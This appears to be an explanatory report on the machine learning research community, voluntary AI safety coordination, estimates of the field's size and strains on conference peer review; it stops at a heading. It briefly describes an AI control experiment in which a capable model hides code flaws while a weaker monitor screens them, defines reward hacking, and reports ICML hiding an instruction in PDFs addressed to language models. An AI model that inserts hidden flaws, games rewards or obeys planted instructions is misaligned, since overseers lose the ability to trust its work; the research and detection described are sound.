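# The machine learning research community and the coordination of AI safety outside government

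## Who does AI research and what coordination outside government means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers let a system learn a task from examples, or by trial and error, instead of writing out the rules. Machine learning researchers look for better ways to do this and study how the resulting systems behave. Some design new kinds of neural networks, while others clean training data, write tests to see where a model breaks down, or try to prove why a training method works. The chatbots and software agents that people now call "AI" came out of this field.

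Some of these researchers work on AI safety, which means preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Laws on AI safety are few and recent, so AI companies do much of their safety work by choice, or because other companies, researchers and non-profits have persuaded or pressured them. Coordination outside government means the arrangements through which these groups agree on safety practices and check on one another when no law requires it.

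### Where the research happens

Universities publish most AI research papers, but companies produce almost all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to companies and 4.6% to non-profits, leaving out papers whose authors' affiliation is unknown. The research group Epoch AI lists 87 notable models from companies in 2025, one from a university and seven from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19 of the listed models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

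Computing power explains much of the gap. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the computation used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. In a 2024 survey it cites, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do the training) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Companies train their largest models on at least tens of thousands of these chips. A US government pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, which widens access but does not close the gap in computing power. Academics therefore tend to work on theory, smaller models, or models that companies have released.

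Companies also publish many papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models that people adapt to particular tasks) from 611 academic institutions, 1,425 from 163 companies and 239 from elsewhere, including hospitals and independent researchers. Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university. The company share is growing. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) written only by company staff slightly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, then rose by another 20% in 2025.

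Although more papers are being published, developers have not become more open about the leading models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems, and that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. An outside researcher who wants to check a safety claim about such a model often has to ask the company for access, and the company may refuse.

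### Capabilities research and AI safety research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. One way to do this is to improve the training data. The developers of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, pruned the training text, removed duplicates and selected what remained. This let them match Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

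AI safety research has a different origin. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than people could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their concern into a technical agenda. One of its problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check.

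Work on AI control, which grew out of this agenda, is an example of such research. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a capable model to write code and occasionally hide a flaw in it. A weaker model that they trust reads every program and passes the most suspicious ones to a human. The researchers then measure how many flaws get through and how much human time it took to catch the rest, without making the capable model any better at coding.

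The two fields also need different evidence. A capabilities researcher has to show that a system can do something, which may take only one convincing demonstration, while a safety researcher has to show that nobody can make the system do something, even deliberately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes that a score of 99.9% on a test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This makes safety results harder to establish, and probably harder for rival companies to agree on.

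Some research improves both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the original model to give answers that the second model rates highly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists this among the methods for aligning AI with human values, and developers use it to make models refuse harmful requests. They also used it to make chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, so difficulties with alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) can also hold back capabilities.

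The overlap creates a risk of misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical paper on alignment should include a short assessment of that risk. The overlap also makes the label "safety research" depend on what the researchers intend, so anyone who counts safety researchers has to decide how to classify the mixed cases.

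### Four terms

Many people give only part of their time to safety, so analysts count in **full-time equivalents** (FTEs). The standard definition, which UNESCO's *Goal 9* takes from the OECD's Frascati Manual, divides the hours a person or group actually spent on research in a period, usually a year, by the hours conventionally worked in that period. A professor who gives half the year to safety and two students who give a quarter each together make one FTE. Nobody collects timesheets for AI safety, so *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which puts the field at about 1,100 FTEs, estimated the size of each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and its output. Its total covers technical work, which studies the systems themselves, and non-technical work on policy, governance and advocacy. It acknowledges that the method may miss many company employees who work on safety some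 of the time, although FTEs are especially useful for counting part-time work.

A **frontier developer** is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Definitions of a frontier model vary. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of a state law, defines it as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later adjustments. The law places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Our mission*, from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A fixed computing threshold is simpler to apply but covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The Forum's threshold rises as models improve, but which models meet it depends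 on the tests used.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. **Self-regulation** is broader and covers rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, with or without government backing. That backing affects how far the rules can be enforced. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, their model was FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business because federal law requires those who deal with the public to join, and because a government agency supervises FINRA. An AI body that copied FINRA's rules without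 such a law could expel a member, but the member could go on training models.

### Who acts on safety, and what they can do

Frontier developers have the most direct power, since they own the models. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, restrict who uses it, hold it back or stop training it. Several have written frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance when they would take these steps. But a developer that holds back a model cannot make its competitors do the same.

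Industry associations such as the Frontier Model Forum try to narrow that gap by sharing safety information and writing common guidance. An association can refuse a company that fails its membership conditions, but it cannot impose those conditions on a company that never applies.

Third-party evaluators test a company's models or safety practices but are not owned or run by that company. They can publish what they find if the terms of access allow it, and a bad result can embarrass a developer. They cannot demand access, so they depend on developers to grant it voluntarily. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like that of its own staff, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese news digest.

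Funders, mainly foundations and wealthy donors, decide which safety researchers get salaries and computing time, so they have a large say in which problems researchers study. They can also attach conditions to grants, which gives them influence over non-profits and academics but very little over a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Researchers present their work at conferences, the largest of which, NeurIPS, drew about 26,000 people in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. Conference organisers choose which papers to accept and can require authors to discuss the risks of their work. They have no such control over methods that companies keep secret, because the companies don't submit papers about them.

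Campaign groups try to change what voters, politicians and company staff want. ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays the makers of popular online videos to cover the dangers of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that all the videos on the group's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An audience of that size may well worry a company or persuade a legislator, but the campaigners still depend on others to act. They also disagree about what to ask for. Some want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two opposing sides.

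None of these bodies can compel a developer to do anything. The closest they come is a contract. A developer that breaks one with an evaluator, for example, could end up in court, but a developer that expects an unwelcome result can decline to sign.

### Where government comes in

A pledge arranged by a government is still voluntary if no one can enforce it. The September accord, which six AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026, is voluntary in this sense. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism. President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc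 (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. A company that broke either promise would face no legal penalty, but it would risk its reputation and the displeasure of a government, which matters because governments are large customers and can legislate.

SB 53 is a harder case because it made part of a voluntary practice compulsory. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". A large frontier developer must now publish a framework and comply with it, or face civil penalties. The company still largely decides what goes into it. It defines its own thresholds for danger and may change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, though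 the law does not require it to hire any. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "very light-touch".

Laws matter to voluntary coordination where, as here, a voluntary arrangement depends on them. Government institutes matter in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models largely because developers agree to let it. The line between voluntary and legally required checks may also move. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported new Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. If those became law, some outside checks would presumably no longer depend on a company's permission.

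### Why the number of researchers and the quality of coordination are linked

Researchers can develop a safety method, but getting every developer to use it takes coordination. If five developers run an expensive test and a sixth skips it, the public is still exposed to the sixth developer's model. Stanford HAI found that developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks for frontier models, and that transparency about foundation models declined in 2025, so developers are either not using available methods or not reporting that they do. Hiring more researchers would not by itself have changed that. Weak coordination can also shrink the research effort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition draws both people and AI systems away from safety and into capabilities work. Competition also leaves less time for safety research. If developers move twice as fast,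 safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at any given level before stronger ones replace them. Coordination also depends on research, since companies can only agree to adopt a method that somebody has already invented and tested well enough for competitors to trust it.

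## How large the machine learning research community is

Nobody keeps a register of machine learning researchers, and estimates of their number depend on who is counted. Tens of thousands of people take part in the field's main conferences. Several hundred thousand have published AI research, patented an invention or released a model or dataset. The people who train the most capable models probably number a few thousand, but companies do not publish that figure.

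Estimates of the size of the machine learning community can differ more than seventyfold, depending on who is counted. In 2017 the Montreal startup Element AI estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could create machine learning systems, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, which could not establish how the company got that number. That December the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners. In 2018 the Californian data company Diffbot found 720,325 people with machine learning skills, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*.

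### Authors

One way to count researchers is to collect the names on published papers and remove the duplicates. Duplicates are hard to identify because two people may share a name and one person may publish under two spellings. The count also depends on which papers are included. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found 5,359 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), between 2003 and 2012. Peng reported in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* that a much broader study, by a Chinese office of the UN's industrial development agency and the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data, covered nearly 200,000 researchers. Their papers dated from 2015 to 2024, according to Asia Business Daily. That total would still include a student who co-wrote one paper in 2015 and then left the field.

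The broadest recent count comes from the data company Zeki, which looks for people with some visible AI output, including papers, datasets and models. Stanford HAI reports Zeki's 2025 figures for 21 countries, which add up to about 523,000 people. The United States has 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. The data exclude China, so the world total must be much higher. But only 42% of those in the United States hold a doctorate, and many people on the list probably build products and do little research.

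Author counts leave out anyone who does not publish. They also weight all authors equally, so a doctor who supplied scans for a medical imaging paper counts as much as the person who designed the network. Equal weighting matters more as teams grow, and the average number of authors on an accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

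### Conferences

Most of the exact numbers that conference organisers publish every year are not counts of researchers. The International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026), received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355. ICML (2026) received 24,661 and accepted 6,552. NeurIPS had 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so adding these figures together would count some papers two or three times.

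Reviewer counts are easier to interpret, because each reviewer is one person who knows the field well enough to judge a paper. NeurIPS (2025) had 21,921 technical reviewers, and ICLR had 18,054 for its 2026 conference. Many people review for both, so adding the two numbers would count them twice, but the larger number is a reasonable lower bound on the size of the active research community.

Conference attendance depends heavily on the venue. ICML drew a little over 8,000 people to Vancouver in 2025. By opening day in Seoul in July 2026, it had 20,456 in-person registrations and 2,333 online. The field did not grow that much in a year. In-person places in Seoul sold out for the first time, so even that figure understates demand. Attendance also includes entrepreneurs and engineers, and leaves out researchers who could not afford the trip or get a visa. Stanford HAI puts total attendance at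 16 AI conferences in 2025 at 101,120, but this counts people once for each conference they attended.

### Job profiles, staff lists and surveys

Counts based on job profiles include company staff who never publish. The clearest example is Diffbot's count, which included 221,592 people in the United States. It counted people who listed machine learning as a skill, whether or not they did research, so it may well include programmers who had only used a machine learning library at work. The count is also eight years old, and the number of people who would list the skill today is almost certainly much higher.

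Staff lists can give a better picture of a single company than papers do. Zhang (2025), reporting on the Dongbi study, gives Microsoft 714 AI researchers in China, or 29.0% of its worldwide total, which implies about 2,460 in all. But Dongbi worked from papers, so it counted only researchers who had published. A list built from staff pages or LinkedIn would include some who had not, though job titles such as "member of technical staff" do not show who does research.

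Surveys are better for estimating what share of researchers work in industry, or how much computing power they have, than for counting researchers. A survey needs a list of people to contact, and if the list comes from conference papers, it leaves out people who don't publish.

### How fast the community is growing

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. The yearly growth rate follows from the ratio of the two numbers and the six years between them:

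- 12,249 ÷ 2,701 = 4.535
- 4.535^(1/6) = 1.287

Accepted papers therefore grew by about 29% a year, doubling roughly every two years and nine months. Growth has since sped up. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), an article from the cloud company Nebius, counts 7,896 main-track papers at this year's NeurIPS. Adding the ICLR and ICML figures gives about 19,800 papers in 2026, some 60% more than in 2025.

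The number of people has grown much more slowly. Registrations for NeurIPS rose from 13,000 in 2019 to about 26,400 in 2025, or 12 to 13% a year. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications of all kinds in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, which is growth of under 9% a year.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, set out how papers and people are related. They divide each paper equally among its authors, so that an author of a four-person paper gets a quarter of a paper. The total then has to satisfy a simple identity:

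papers = number of authors × average output per author

Average output per researcher equals the number of papers that carry a typical author's name, divided by the average team size. Suppose 2,000 people work in teams of four and each person's name is on two papers. They produce 2,000 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1,000 papers. If each person's name is on three papers the following year and teams stay the same size, the same 2,000 people produce 1,500 papers, an increase of 50%.

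We can expect this because AI tools make papers quicker to write and researchers can split one project into several papers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the ICML programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many submissions with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has worsened the problem of excess submissions.

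Yet Li and colleagues found almost no sign of it in the totals up to 2025. Growth in the number of authors accounted for 101.4% of the growth in ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025. The share exceeds 100% because the number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of papers, so average output per author fell a little. Some established authors published more, but many newcomers with low output offset this.

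The number of authors is growing faster than the field as a whole, most likely because many of the new authors were already researchers. Li and colleagues found that most people posting their first computer science paper on arXiv, the main preprint site, had published elsewhere before. A statistician or biologist who starts sending papers to ICML adds to the count of machine learning authors without adding to the total number of scientists. Each of the three conferences also accepts about a quarter of what it receives, so a rise in submissions leads to a similar rise in accepted papers. The 29% is best read as the growth of publishing at three popular venues. The number of people doing machine learning research has probably grown more slowly, and it is still unclear whether the jump in 2026 came from more authors or from more papers per author.

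### Where researchers work

China has the largest national research community by most measures based on papers. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) counts 30,000 active AI researchers there and finds that China's output in 2024 matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined.

Estimates of the number of AI publications vary widely. The Digital Science report counts 60,000 worldwide in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined*. That is less than a quarter of Stanford HAI's figure for the same year. A third count, which focuses on AI used in other sciences, gives China alone 273,900, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*. Estimates of regional shares are more consistent. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of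 publications to China, 11.1% to Europe and 7.3% to the United States, which also puts China roughly level with the other two combined. But it could not assign a country to 39% of publications.

The United States does better in comparisons of leading researchers, but its lead has shrunk. Almost three-fifths of top AI researchers worked there in 2019 and two-fifths in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review (2024), citing the think tank MacroPolo. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that the United States still produced a larger share of top researchers than China, although China's number of AI graduates was growing faster. The Dongbi study, by contrast, places 50 of its top 100 researchers in China and 20 in the United States. It ranks people by papers and citations, which disadvantages researchers whose employers keep results secret. Migration is unlikely to restore the American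 lead soon, because Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017. A safety practice that spread only through American universities and companies would not reach a large part of the field.

Universities employ most of the people who publish, but the mix of sectors varies by country. Companies account for about a quarter of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones, while government institutions produce a quarter of Chinese publications. Universities may also be starting to recruit a larger share of new researchers again. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of Stanford's survey, reports that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the additional graduates went into academia, not industry.

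### What companies no longer publish

Developers have become less open about their models. In 2020, by Stanford HAI's count, they released the training code for about as many notable models as they withheld it for. By 2023 they withheld it for most, and the gap has widened since. Frontier developers have also stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. In 2025 the most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 notable models, was access through a programming interface, which lets outsiders query a model but not inspect it.

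Companies are also less prominent among the most influential papers than they were. Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022, but only six of the top 100 of 2024. These figures probably overstate the decline. Google alone had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Citations for recent years are also still coming in.

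Nobody can say what percentage of frontier research goes unpublished, because outsiders do not know the total. Because of this secrecy, the people closest to the leading models are the most likely to be missing from a count of researchers.

### The people who build frontier models

A small part of this community builds frontier models. These people design and run the training, prepare the data, write the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and test the result. The group does not include sales staff, most product engineers, or the many company researchers who work on other things.

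"A few thousand" is a guess at the order of magnitude. If ten developers each had 200 people doing this work, the total would be 2,000, and if each had 1,000, it would be 10,000. Both assumptions are plausible, and no public staff data shows which is closer. As AI agents take over some of the work, it is also getting harder to decide who counts. It is fairly safe to say that the group is a small fraction of the tens of thousands who attend the big conferences, and that it works for a handful of employers. An agreement among those employers could therefore reach most frontier developers' staff without involving the wider field.

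| Who is counted | Date | Number | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at ICML or NeurIPS | 2003–2012 | 5,359 | Predates most of the field's growth | *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* |
| NeurIPS technical reviewers | 2025 | 21,921 | One conference; a lower bound only | NeurIPS |
| ICML registrations, in person and online | July 2026 | 22,789 | Limited by venue size; includes non-researchers | ICML |
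| NeurIPS attendance | December 2026 | About 35,000 | Includes non-researchers | Sokolov and Kogan |
| Attendance at 16 AI conferences | 2025 | 101,120 | Counts repeat visitors more than once | Stanford HAI |
| Active AI researchers in China | 2025 | 30,000 | One country; narrow definition of AI research | Digital Science |
| Researchers in the Dongbi study | 2015–2024 | Nearly 200,000 | Includes people who have since left the field | Peng |
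| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries | 2025 | About 523,000 | Omits China; includes many who are not researchers | Stanford HAI |
| People whose profiles show machine learning skills | 2018 | 720,325 | Old; a skill is not a research job | Xconomy |
| People who build frontier models | 2026 | Perhaps 2,000–10,000 | Rests on assumed team sizes, not staff data | Illustrative calculation above |

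## How good machine learning research is and how it is checked

Machine learning researchers check one another's work mainly through conferences, which review papers before accepting them. This review screens out weak papers fairly well but is unreliable at choosing among the rest, and the growth in submissions has heavily strained it. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so mistakes in code or data can go unnoticed. Safety research has these problems too, and researchers publish some of it without formal review. A better score on a safety test also does not always mean that a model is safer.

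### From submission to decision

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes a fairly typical procedure. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, plus references, appendices and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Reviewers bid for papers they would like to read, and software uses the bids to help match papers to reviewers. Each reviewer writes comments and gives a score. The authors reply, then discuss the paper with the reviewers and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. The reviewers and area chair finish the discussion in private, then the area chair and a more senior colleague decide whether to accept the paper.

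Growth causes trouble at every step, starting with submission. AI tools have made it easy to produce what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects", whose authors may be unable to check their own claims. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review, so they added reviewing work but no reviewers. For 2027, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, or to one if no author on the paper could review. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the conference still had 40,458 papers with public ratings by early November, more than twice the previous year's number.

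Conferences struggle to assign papers to suitable reviewers because experts are scarce and some people cheat. In 2025 NeurIPS had to fill many area chair posts with first-time volunteers. Some reviewers had also formed collusion rings, bidding to review their friends' papers so they could praise them, and others had set up fake accounts. The organisers therefore gave bids less weight and relied more on automatic matching, which they think sent some papers to the wrong reviewers.

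ICLR papers had about four reviews each until 2026, but the 2027 papers had 3.09 on average by early November. Even so, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this first round took 188 years of working time, assuming three hours per review. ICLR also cut its rating scale from six levels to four, which produces many ties. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, where authors often put proofs and experimental details.

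An author's reply can correct a reviewer's mistake, but it can also wear the reviewer down. The NeurIPS organisers noticed that some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5%. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these changes, assuming that the replies contained no new information. In the simulation, reviewers agreed more, but the list of accepted papers got worse. Real replies contain information, but we can't tell from the scores alone how often they improve a decision.

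Area chairs can overrule the reviewers' scores at the last step. NeurIPS accepted some papers in 2025 because area chairs defended them, and rejected some highly rated ones because area chairs found faults that the reviewers had missed. This works only if area chairs have time to read closely. They had extra work at ICLR 2026 because someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers during the discussion period, and threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its earlier value and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended.

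### When two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%).

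Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions. The reviewers did not know that another committee was judging the same paper. The results for 882 papers were:

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
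| **Committee A accepted** | 99 | 107 |
| **Committee A rejected, or authors withdrew** | 96 | 580 |

The table shows how much of an accepted list would change under a different committee:

- Committee A accepted 99 + 107 = 206 papers. Committee B turned down 107 of them, or 51.9%.
- Committee B accepted 99 + 96 = 195 papers. Committee A turned down 96 of them, or 49.2%.
- Taken together, 203 of 401 acceptances, or 50.6%, would not have survived a second review.

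The two committees disagreed on only 23% of all papers, because both rejected most submissions. A committee that accepted papers at random would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted, a higher share than these committees did. The results were close to those of 2014, so review had apparently not become more arbitrary as the conference grew.

Committees agreed even less on the best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Many split decisions concerned borderline papers, and 48% of responses to the organisers' follow-up survey described no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

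NeurIPS has not run the experiment a third time, so estimates for later years come from statistical models. Arbuzov and colleagues model each rating as the paper's quality, defined as whatever independent reviewers would agree on, plus a random error. At ICLR 2027 the variance of the errors was 4.21 times the variance of quality, so two reviews of the same paper had a correlation of 1/(1 + 4.21), or 0.19, down from 0.27 in 2023. When the team simulated a second committee, it accepted 56% of the originally accepted papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Random selection would have accepted 32%.

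These figures describe first-round ratings. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, studied the scores that reviewers gave after discussion at ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found no significant trend. Whether review got worse over those years therefore depends on how much reviewers learn from discussion. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that they learn little, since the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. In the simulation, most of the drop in accuracy in 2027 came from having fewer reviews and a coarser scale.

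### AI-written reviews

Many reviewers now use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do part of their work. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram classed nearly all the reviews for the 2022 conference, held before such tools were common, as human-written, which suggests that it seldom mistakes human writing for AI.

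Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR predicted the final decision less well than human reviews did. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Part of this gap may arise because ICLR told area chairs which reviews looked AI-generated, so the chairs could discount them. More worryingly, when the team had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, AI reviewers raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points. An author could do the same without breaking any conference rule.

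A system built for reviewing papers did better. In autumn 2025 AAAI, another large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, for less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But 49% of the reviewers and area chairs who answered thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. The survey was voluntary, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

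In a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, *APRES* (2026) found that AI reviewers also agree with one another more than human committees do. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by choosing the papers with the most references.

Bans on using language models in peer review are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 imposed a ban on some of its reviewers, all of whom had agreed to it. It then hid an instruction in each PDF telling any language model to include two random phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 506 reviewers. The conference rejected 497 papers because the person reviewing on the authors' behalf had broken the rule. The method caught only careless users, and in a later anonymous survey 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted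 using a language model.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that accompanied that survey. Allowing reviewers limited AI help had almost no effect on scores or decisions compared with banning it. However, many reviewers in the no-AI group used AI anyway, which weakens the evidence that AI help is harmless.

### AI-written papers and invented citations

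Authors use AI heavily too. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, required people to write the text themselves. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for breaking this rule, and asked for evidence of compliance for another 123. In the more technical track for datasets and evaluations, the share of sampled submissions in which Pangram flagged at least 90% of the text as AI-written rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026. A flagged passage may still contain some human writing, and good research can come with AI-written prose, but reviewers then have to work out whether authors have checked what they submitted.

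Invented citations are easier to prove. Language models sometimes make up references that look real, and authors paste them in. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025 and found 100 such references in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that the share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a single year, and cites a survey in which 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

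A false reference shows that a paper's authors failed to check something simple. This is a reason to doubt that they checked harder things, but it does not prove that their results are wrong. Conferences have responded by rejecting papers. ICLR 2026 searched submissions automatically, had at least three people look at each suspect paper, and rejected those whose references were confirmed to be invented. ACL, the main language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers in 2026 after it had already accepted them.

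CERN Courier (2026) reported that the preprint site arXiv now suspends authors for a year if it finds conclusive evidence of unchecked AI output, such as a made-up reference or a leftover instruction from the model. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

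### Errors that reviewers seldom catch

A paper can pass review and still report a result that nobody else can reproduce. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. Some of the other papers may have left out a necessary detail, so their results were not necessarily false. Results from frontier models are even harder for outsiders to reproduce.

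NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not generally require it. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) proposes a less demanding check, in which authors would submit the logs and results of their main experiments and at least one reviewer would confirm that these match the paper. This would catch careless reporting, though someone determined to cheat could forge the logs.

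Data leakage is a subtler error. Researchers test a model on data it has not seen in training, and leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process anyway. The model then scores better than it would in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, mostly by scientists applying machine learning to their own subjects. In its main example, several studies had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. The advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan removed the leakage. Tests of language models can have a similar problem, because developers train the models on text from the internet, where many test questions and answers are available.

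A benchmark can also be invalid, meaning it does not measure what its name suggests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined a test of AI agents that handle airline customer service. In some tasks, the correct response was to refuse the request and leave the booking database unchanged. The test checked the database, so an agent that did nothing passed those tasks and scored 38% overall. A reviewer could not have detected this flaw from a table of scores alone.

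### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

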